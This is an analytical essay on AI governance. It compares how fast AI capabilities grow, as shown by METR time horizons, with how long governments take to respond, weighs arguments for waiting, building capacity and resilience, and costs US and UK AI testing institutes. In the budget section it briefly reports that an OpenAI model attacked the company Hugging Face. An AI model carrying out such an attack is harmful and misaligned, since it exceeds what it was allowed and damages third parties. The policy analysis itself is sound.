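The logarithm counts the doublings between the two levels. Suppose an outbreak that doubles weekly becomes unacceptable at 102,400 cases, and doctors first notice it at 100. The government has ten doublings, or ten weeks, of warning. If better surveillance finds the outbreak at ten cases, the warning time rises to just over 13 weeks. Finding the first case would give the longest possible warning, which is less than 17 weeks.

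Making detection ten times as sensitive always gains about 3.3 doublings of time. For a threat with METR's doubling time, that is about a year. Gaining a second year would require detection 100 times as sensitive as the original, and a third would require 1,000 times. For a technology at Azhar's threshold, a single tenfold improvement would add 24 years. The falling cost of reading DNA suggests that detection can also improve exponentially, although cheaper sequencing does not make disease surveillance proportionally more sensitive.

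### Doubling time against response delay

A government acts in time if its warning time is longer than its response delay. If the response delay is L and the threat doubles every D, the government must detect the threat before it exceeds 1/2^(L/D) of the harmful level. With an 18-month delay, a threat that doubles every 3.6 months must be detected by the time it reaches one thirty-second of the harmful level. If the threat grows 10% a year, the government can detect it as late as 87% of that level.

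Exponential growth therefore outruns a government only when the doubling time is short relative to the government's response delay. Azhar's 10% threshold covers many technologies that a slow government could still handle, so whether a technology counts as "exponential" in his sense is a poor guide to whether anyone can govern it.

Whether a faster response is worth its drawbacks depends on how fast the threat grows. If the threat doubles every 3.6 months, cutting the response delay from 18 months to nine reduces growth during the delay from 32-fold to less than sixfold. At Azhar's threshold, the same cut reduces growth from 15% to 7%, which would rarely justify an emergency procedure that skips public consultation.

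Governments can also change the doubling time. Technology Liberation Front criticizes much writing on the pacing problem for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adjust. That criticism also applies to the formulas if people treat D as fixed. Quarantine slows an epidemic, and AI developers depend on chips, electricity and money that governments can tax or restrict. A policy that doubled the doubling time would reduce growth during the delay as much as halving the delay would. But the policy would have its own response delay and could reduce benefits along with dangers.

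### Capability, harm and how long growth lasts

A time horizon measures what AI models can do on tests, not the harm they cause. METR cautions that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs require knowledge of earlier work and dealing with other people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

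In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared projections based on test scores with figures from inside AI companies. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, the projection was 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times what Google measured.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if that ratio stayed constant, real-world performance would trail the projections by only about 18 months at METR's rate. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening. If so, performance is doubling more slowly on real work than on tests, and governments have more time than METR's figure implies.

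Harm may not track either measure closely. An AI model that can carry out nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may be of little use to an attacker who can't do the tenth. Capability could double several times with little visible damage, and the damage could rise sharply once a model can carry out all ten steps. A government that watched only for damage would get almost no warning. Capability tests give more warning, but they also raise alarms about abilities that nobody misuses.

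Growth can also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reason it gave was that companies can quickly expand reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, only while it uses a small share of their computing power. A 3.6-month doubling time is also about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

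Other evidence from that month points toward faster growth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress at the company that makes the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

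Nobody can tell from past growth where it will stop. METR explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A ceiling protects people only if it lies below the level at which the technology does unacceptable harm. If that level is five doublings away and growth stops after ten, the government still has to act within five.

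### Comparing technology with law

Downes's formula describes one curve for technology and another for institutions, but nobody has a unit that fits both, so a chart with a steep line for technology and a shallow line for government is only a metaphor. Marchant could measure the number of internet hosts and the cost of DNA sequencing, but the speed of law has no similar measure. Because one good statute may do more than fifty bad ones, the number passed in a year would be a poor substitute.

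Even the technology curve depends on the choice of unit, so steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, need not mean steady doubling in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can rank AI models but can't show how many times better one is than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a specific case of this problem. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian estimated that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

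The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Systematic errors in the human times could still shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at the current rate would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months. The reanalysis could not test for the bias that would arise if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks.

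A threat's doubling time can be compared with a government's response delay without measuring "the amount of law", because both are in months. Calculating a warning time is harder, because it requires a harmful level on the same scale as the threat. Epidemiologists can state that level in infections or hospital beds. There is no agreed time horizon at which an AI model becomes unacceptably dangerous, so a government can estimate how fast the time horizon is growing without knowing how long it has left to act.

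### Acting on a forecast

A government can do much of its slow work before a threat is visible. Suppose 15 months of an 18-month response delay go to drafting a rule, hiring staff and obtaining legal authority. If the government completes that work in advance, and the rule takes effect once tests show a specified capability, only three months of delay remain. A threat that doubles every 3.6 months would then grow 1.8-fold between the warning and the response, instead of 32-fold.

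Forecasts can be wrong. A government that expected five doublings in 18 months would wait 32 months if the doubling time returned to METR's long-run average. Being 14 months early does little harm if the government has drafted a law and trained a team, but much more if it has banned a useful product.

Forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, show how hard it is to judge a prediction before its deadline. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered these figures much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, although the uncertainty around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for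 public models on a newer, harder set of tasks. The change of tasks prevents an exact comparison, but the original forecast looks better than it did in March. A government that had rewritten its plans in March might have overreacted.

Acting early can be sensible even if most alarms are false. A $1 billion precaution that would prevent a possible $20 billion loss is worth taking if the chance of that loss exceeds 5%. At a 10% chance, nine out of ten such precautions would be unnecessary, but together they would still save twice what they cost. Legislators would have to defend those nine, though, and people who favor waiting can fairly point to the products and research that each one held back.

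Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct. A government with an uncertain forecast can apply this by starting with measures that are easy to reverse, such as testing, reporting requirements and reserve staff, and saving those that are hard to undo for when the evidence is stronger. This limits the harm from false alarms, but it works only if the government can move to stronger measures fast enough, given the threat's doubling time.

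## The cases for holding back on new rules

A detailed rule for a young technology depends on a prediction of how people will build and use it. Several groups of writers think governments predict technology so badly that they should write few new rules for AI, at least for now. Instead, some want governments to spend heavily on preparation, some would rely on markets, existing law and voluntary standards, and others would focus on helping society withstand harm.

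Rules written early can rest on predictions that soon fail. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives two examples. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the US Congress tried to regulate home taping in advance, but the personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost as soon as it passed. SB 1047, a California bill, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, a limit that seemed sensible in the summer of 2024. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, changing the limit would have required another law.

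*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how US states once regulated elevators. Many barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute, a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

Writers who favor restraint chose these examples, and bad forecasts don't always lead to premature rules. Winter and Bullock point out that the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year, doubling about every three years. An official who made the same mistake about a dangerous technology would act too late.

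### Building capacity and delaying rules

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, call their strategy radical optionality. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building up their ability to regulate well later. The argument concerns "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and it has four assumptions:

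1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight will take years, so society can't wait until the technology exists.

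The fourth assumption makes uncertainty a reason to act. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure ways to test models and share information, and drafting flexible legal powers all take a long time. Winter and Bullock argue that if a government starts only when the dangers are unmistakable, it will probably be too late to respond proportionately. It may then regulate too harshly, because it is acting late and knows little. Preparation shortens the response delay without committing anyone to a particular rule.

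Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals would give governments information. AI companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details privately to a federal agency, and auditors would check both. The Biden administration proposed such a reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock say would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock also want legal protection for employees who report serious dangers even when their employer has broken no law, more government testing of models, and a reserve of private experts officials could call on in an emergency. Where rules are necessary, they prefer ones that take effect only after a specified trigger, and definitions that an agency can update.

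They call the strategy radical because they would put almost no limit on the money, effort and political capital that governments devote to it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, its expected benefit would justify these resources a thousand times over.

Whether that is true depends on how much the measure achieves when it works. At $10 million a life, lowering every American's chance of death by one in a million is worth about $3.4 billion. A $10 billion program with a 5% chance of success would break even if success lowered the risk of extinction by a modest 0.006 percentage points or so. To repay its cost a thousand times over, success would have to lower the risk by about six points, which is impossible if the total risk is 1%. This calculation leaves out the help that Winter and Bullock expect preparation to give society in gaining more of AI's benefits.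 Their reasoning supports spending a lot on promising measures, but each one still needs an estimate of what it would accomplish.

### Misuse, capture and decay

Critics worry that a government with new regulatory tools will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) concedes that nobody can promise it won't. *Radical Optionality* argues that reporting rules, testing and better hiring are hard to abuse, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They think the US government has already misused such powers against Anthropic, in a dispute over a defense contract.

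A government can move beyond voluntary measures quickly, as happened in June 2026. On 2 June an executive order set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and to work with the government on future releases. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime" that officials run at their own discretion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* also argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. According to Lawfare, some officials had wanted to go further, and the president's chief economic adviser suggested making companies prove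 that models are safe before release, as drug makers must.

The government has long had the power to impose export controls, so denying it new testing staff would not have prevented this. With better information and published standards, officials might have issued a narrower order. But the episode also weakens part of Winter and Bullock's reply, which relies on Congress and the White House to restrain agencies. White House supervision offers little protection when the administration itself favors the restriction. A company that voluntarily shares worrying test results might also give officials grounds to block its product.

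Dickinson also raises regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A large company has much to gain from shaping a rule, while each member of the public has little reason to resist. Winter and Bullock report that OpenAI and Anthropic support more government testing and that some leading companies have asked for audits. The measures may be cheap and sensible, or large companies may expect to bear the cost more easily than small rivals. If the government employed its own experts, agencies would depend less on companies for advice. The proposed reserve would help less, because its members would still work in the industry.

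Winter and Bullock say little about what happens to capacity that a government builds but doesn't use. If an agency hires 100 specialists and loses 15% a year without replacing them, about 44 remain after five years, and some of what they know will be out of date. Testing new models and reading company reports would keep part of the staff in practice. A reserve of outside experts, or a rule that has not yet been triggered, gets no such regular use, and legislators may be tempted to cut its funding after a few quiet years.

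### Permissionless innovation, existing law and soft law

Many free-market writers would build less government capacity. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", the idea that society does best when people don't need prior approval to create something. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls the opposite, precautionary approach "mother, may I". According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

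This position is more plausible if existing law already covers most of the harm that AI might do. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and court decisions on discrimination. Dickinson argues that the general law of negligence, product liability and defamation can handle many cases that look new. Liability for defamation, for example, depends on publishing a false and damaging statement through some fault, whoever or whatever composed it. That principle can cover ChatGPT's false statement that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, without a new legal category for defamation by machine. A Georgia court applied the same principle in a 1983 case about a phone company that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it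 in rear".

Dickinson admits that some AI systems strain these doctrines. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that doesn't exist, the cause may be the code, the training data or an interaction between several systems, and investigators may be unable to tell which. Dickinson argues that courts could still adapt, and that not every accident entitles the victim to compensation.

Many writers who oppose detailed legislation favor soft law as a supplement to these general rules. Soft law can be effective when someone other than the government can enforce it. Marchant gives the example of stem cell research, where leading journals publish only scientists who follow agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore guidelines, and courts can treat a well-established guideline as the standard of reasonable care. But when Marchant and a colleague examined 634 soft-law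 programs for AI, about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. Marchant also notes that companies have less reason to follow guidelines that reduce their profits.

Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, compares two American attempts to turn voluntary standards into binding ones. One began with a voluntary cybersecurity framework that NIST published in 2014. Auditors of federal agencies began using its categories in 2016, and in 2017 the White House gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying it. Agencies that did poorly risked cuts to their technology budgets. The framework then spread to government contractors, and states including Ohio and Utah gave companies that follow such standards a defense against lawsuits over data breaches.

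The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, published in 2012, also began as a voluntary code. In 2015 the administration drafted a law to make it enforceable. Industry called the draft excessive, privacy groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it. Liu's explanation for the difference is that the government could pressure its own agencies and contractors through budgets and purchases, but had no similar leverage over private companies that collected people's data.

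The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI is also soft law, since it asks companies to submit models for review up to 30 days before they give trusted partners access. Liu thinks the government could make it more binding through AI purchasing, as it did with cybersecurity. That would give the government influence only over companies that want federal contracts.

### What waiting is worth

Rinehart's case against passing AI bills borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company with one can wait to see how a market develops, and that flexibility is itself valuable. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option, and that by passing a law now, they give up the chance to pass a better one when they know more.

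The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck identified three features that make waiting valuable for an investor: at least part of the cost can't be recovered, the reward is uncertain, and the investor has some choice about timing. An earlier post on the Technology Liberation Front blog applies all three to regulation. Governments rarely repeal rules, they can't be sure that a rule will help, and they can usually postpone a decision.

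Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that would force companies to spend $4 billion redesigning a product, money they could not recover if the legislature later repealed the rule. There is an even chance that the product is harmless. If it is harmful, it will do $2 billion of damage in its first year, $4 billion in its second and $8 billion in its third, after which a different product will replace it. The rule would prevent all damage from the day it took effect. The legislature can adopt the rule now, or wait for conclusive evidence and adopt it only if the product is harmful.

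| Choice | Net benefit if harmful | Net benefit if harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | $10 billion | −$4 billion | $3 billion |
| Wait one year for evidence | $8 billion | 0 | $4 billion |
| Wait two years for evidence | $4 billion | 0 | $2 billion |

Adopting the rule now would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, since its average benefit is $3 billion. But if the evidence arrives within a year, waiting is better, because the legislature risks $2 billion of damage to avoid wasting $4 billion. If the evidence takes two years, the damage during the wait would come to $6 billion, so it is better to act at once.

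In general, waiting is the better choice as long as

p × L < (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the harm is real, L is the damage during the wait that an immediate rule would have prevented, and C is the irrecoverable cost of the rule. Damage that grows faster than officials learn will eventually make the left side larger.

The result also depends on how easily the legislature can undo the rule. If companies could recover half of the $4 billion after a repeal, adopting the rule now and repealing it a year later if the product proved harmless would be worth $4 billion on average, the same as waiting. Rinehart's argument is therefore strongest against rules that force permanent changes and much weaker against reporting requirements, which cost little and are easy to drop.

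Waiting also has to produce information, so someone has to test the product or collect reports of harm. If the legislature learned nothing in a year and adopted the rule anyway, it would gain only $2 billion on average and would have done better to act at once. In the example, getting the evidence after one year instead of two raises the value of the best choice from $3 billion to $4 billion, so the legislature should be willing to pay up to $1 billion for the research needed to get it sooner. Rinehart's argument is therefore closer to Winter and Bullock's than either side's tone suggests. It supports paying for testing and monitoring while holding back on rules, but it also limits how much testing and monitoring are worth.

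### Harm that cannot be undone

The case for waiting is much weaker when the damage would be large and permanent. Suppose a $4 billion rule would prevent another $16 trillion disaster like COVID-19, and the disaster might strike while regulators wait for more evidence. Even if the chance of that is only 1%, the expected loss from waiting is $160 billion, about 40 times what waiting could save. Liability law doesn't solve this problem, because courts award compensation after the harm and no company could pay for a loss of that size.

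Winter and Bullock argue that support for a hands-off approach usually depends on doubting that AI will become very powerful. Few people would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, and Winter and Bullock expect transformative AI to have military uses that might be as important. Rinehart answers worries about existential risk by saying that detection matters more than prevention. But detection is enough only when the warning comes early enough for a response, so relying on it requires a government or an industry that can act quickly.

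Free-market writers can answer that an early rule may fail to prevent the disaster. If nobody understands the danger yet, legislators are likely to target the wrong thing. If the $4 billion rule has only a 1% chance of addressing the right danger, its expected benefit falls from $160 billion to $1.6 billion, less than it costs. The Technology Liberation Front post adds that every new technology creates many possible accidents, only some of which happen, so a government that legislated against all of them would pay for many useless rules.

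They can also point out that some losses from regulation are permanent. Winter and Bullock accept that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned fuels that pollute the air instead. A medicine that arrives ten years late doesn't help patients who have already died. These losses should count, but they don't make the two sides equal, because a society can usually still adopt a technology it has delayed but can't recover from extinction.

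The same reasoning applies to laws that forbid regulation. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because it would have taken away the states' options without replacing them with a federal rule. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so a mistake would have been hard to correct. Free-market writers are more worried about the cost of complying with many different state rules. Thierer told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that Congress needed to act promptly on a national framework for AI. Such a framework could simplify the law, but a long ban on state rules would give up the flexibility that Rinehart wants regulators to keep.

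### Resilience and the pace of human change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan resist drastic rules for a different reason. They argue that AI's effects depend on much more than what AI can do. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many AI executives take the power seriously and ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Others notice the obstacles but treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, and resist even useful changes. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously.

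Medicine is Kapoor and colleagues' main example. However quickly AI finds promising drugs, clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether researchers could do some of the testing on computers, and whether regulators could speed up the process without making it less safe. An enthusiast who overlooks the trials, or a skeptic who only points them out, might miss these questions. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change.

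Narayanan and Kapoor first set out this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of what they wrote about jobs but not their view of the dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, as arguing that AI can develop dangerous abilities even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may sell.

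In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. A hospital may need years to change how it works, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it becomes available. Slow organizational change therefore offers no protection against misuse. The risk depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

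Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience, which they define as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. When internet worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Automated programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited greatly from these tools because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. For biological attacks, which require materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures also help when an attacker doesn't use AI.

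Some who favor holding back on new rules doubt that restricting AI models would work for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the basic methods for building AI are widely known. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities away from everyone, a government would need increasingly severe controls over what people may publish and release. These skeptics object less to early testing, because it could give defenders time to prepare.

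But building resilience is itself a form of organizational change, which Kapoor and colleagues expect to be slow. If a capability becomes available to everyone four months after its first release, and a hospital takes a year from that release to replace its vulnerable systems, attackers have eight months to exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet went through such a period, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. Their examples show that defenders eventually caught up with earlier threats, but not that defenders will catch up before a more capable attacker does permanent damage.

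Organizations are also adopting AI quickly in some of the places where a failure would be most serious. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly becoming essential to the basic operation of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. An electricity company becomes less resilient if it starts to depend on AI before learning to secure it.

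Resilience also requires a lot from government. Officials can restrict a model with a single order to one company, but protecting thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to run early warning systems and get information to the people who need it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government isn't known for doing these things well, and they suspect this is one reason restrictions look attractive. They would rather fix the ordinary process of making policy, but until then, their approach depends on capacities the government may not have.

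## What governments spend and what their tasks would cost

All of these approaches except the most hands-off need people in government who understand the new technology. For AI, the best-documented part of their work is testing frontier models. The United States and Britain publish budgets for the offices that do this testing, and two American groups have estimated what it would cost to do it well.

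### The American budget

Congress gave the US testing center $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. (Fiscal 2024 began in October 2023.) Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the 2026 wording, which directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million to the center, so NIST could spend less than $10 million on the center that year.

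The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies pay for better computer systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates the center's current budget at about $15 million a year by spreading the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026. But agencies normally have to repay such loans. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, proposed an amendment on reimbursing loans but withdrew it.

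For 2027 the president requested $27 million for the center, $16 million more than its base of $11 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. (A NIST presentation in June gave $28 million, apparently because it counted an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work as part of the center's budget.) The increase would create 34 positions, including AI researchers, evaluation scientists and specialists in offensive cybersecurity. Since recruits would arrive over the course of the year, NIST budgets for only 25 person-years of work in 2027. Pay and benefits come to $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. Most of the rest would go to contracts, equipment, communications and outside services.

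With the extra $16 million, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with four and five without it. The increase would therefore pay for four more reports in 2027, at about $4 million each, and seven more a year from 2029, at about $2.3 million each if the increase stays the same. Some of the money would go to developing the tests, so the true cost of a report is lower. Eight reports a year is one every six or seven weeks, for all the models that American and foreign companies release.

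This was the only program increase in NIST's request. Funding for NIST's laboratories would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, with cuts of about a third to quantum science and biotechnology. According to MeriTalk, the same budget proposes to cut $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. That cut is 44 times the testing center's increase. Overall, the budget would reduce the administration's capacity to handle novel risks, despite the increase for the center.

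Congress has not settled the 2027 figures. The House Appropriations Committee approved the House version by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its own bills on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee expresses support for AI research at NIST. Agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), drafted in December, would extend it to 19 March 2027. Agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's rate under a stopgap, so the center has to wait for its increase.

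### Permission to spend and money to spend

Congress usually passes an authorizing law that establishes an agency and sets how much it may receive, then an appropriation that provides the money. The testing center has no authorizing law yet. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to authorize the center, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would allow up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the president requested for 2027.

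Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill. At a hearing in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Obernolte repeated that the center would need close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that the center could use more resources, as FedScoop reported.

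Legislators have found it easier to agree on the center's duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, lists at least 17 of them, including assessing foreign AI models, securing computer systems against attack and writing guidelines for labeling AI-generated images. An office with a small budget and this many duties has to neglect some of them, and it may have no legal guidance on which ones.

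### Britain and other countries

UK AISI is much better funded. The British government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2025) planned to give it £66 million in the 2025–26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $86 million and then $78 million a year, more than five times what the American center has now.

Britain's plan still cuts the institute's budget by 9% at once and makes no allowance for rising prices. If inflation runs at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025–26, so the budget will have fallen 16% in real terms. DSIT describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations". The same plan more than doubles the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which pays for ambitious scientific projects, so the department was able to fund growth where it chose to.

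Canada spends much less. Its government launched an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. The European Union's AI Office is hard to compare with these because it is part of the European Commission and also enforces the AI Act. A budget for the whole office would include lawyers and enforcement staff whom a testing institute doesn't need.

IFP claims that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain, it would spend $850 million a year. This figure appears to be too high. Britain's £66 million for AI testing is about 0.0049% of its public spending, which is about £1.35 trillion a year. The same share of US federal spending, which is about $7 trillion, is roughly $340 million. The $850 million figure would be right only if British public spending were about £540 billion, less than half the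 actual total. The federal comparison somewhat understates Britain's relative spending, because the British total includes schools and police that American states and cities pay for. Matching Britain's spending as a share of GDP would take about $680 million a year.

None of these figures is a good target. Testing a model for its ability to help build a biological weapon costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so the budget need not rise in proportion to the economy. Britain's absolute spending is more informative because it shows that a government can run a respected testing institute for about $80 million a year.

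### The Institute for Progress's costing

IFP reached a similar figure in 2026 by pricing the center's tasks. It took the tasks from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Commerce Department's announcement of the center, sorted them into four groups, and estimated how many people each would need. It based these estimates on interviews with organizations that test AI and on staffing levels at places such as UK AISI. It priced both an "equipped" center that could do all the tasks and a "limited" one that could do only the essentials.

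| Group of tasks | Yearly cost, equipped center | What a limited center would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | Joint work with the Pentagon's research agency, and AI hackathons |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | Anything beyond basic tests and baseline standards |
| Track AI progress and run the tests | $13.7 million | Frequent, comprehensive testing and close work with intelligence agencies |
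| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | Standards for responding to AI incidents, and help protecting companies' secrets |

The four groups add up to $52 million. For each technical employee, IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplied this by 1.8 to cover benefits and a share of NIST's running costs, which gives about $350,000. If the $52 million paid only for such staff, it would employ about 150 people.

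IFP then added managers and support staff, at one for every six to ten technical employees, and a further 10% for other overhead. To that subtotal it added 10% for outside contracts and grants and 8% for computing. These steps give a total of $74 million to $79 million, somewhat below the published $84 million. IFP writes in one passage that the center needs "at least" $84 million and in another that it would cost "up to" that amount. The limited version would cost $26 million, almost exactly what the president requested, so the center will be able to do the minimum if Congress grants the request in full.

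Some of the assumptions probably make the estimate too low. NIST's request comes to about $640,000 a year per new employee, because it includes a lot of equipment and outside contracts. At that rate, the staff IFP has in mind would cost more than $100 million a year, which is close to Obernolte's figure. NIST's rate may overstate the long-run cost, since a growing office has to buy equipment before all its new staff arrive.

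The computing budget is also small, at eight percent of the subtotal, or under $6 million a year. That would be enough only if companies let the center use their systems for much of the testing. Recent experience suggests that tests will need major updates sooner than IFP assumes. METR, for example, had to introduce harder tasks for its time-horizon tests in 2026 as models improved. IFP expects tests to last many years, so that the staff who build them can later move to other work. If tests need frequent updates, the $24.6 million for developing them, already the largest item, will have to continue in full.

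Other assumptions push the estimate up. IFP applies its technical salary to everyone, including administrators who earn much less, although it notes that the same figure understates the pay of senior researchers. Other agencies might develop some of the tests for chemical and nuclear weapons. IFP also wants the center to grow, so a skeptical budget official would ask which tasks the center could drop, even if the arithmetic is right.

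### A center with its own secure computers

In 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a larger proposal, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It estimates setup costs of $155 million to $275 million and running costs of $67 million to $155 million a year. The five-year total would be $490 million to $1.05 billion, compared with $420 million for the equipped center.

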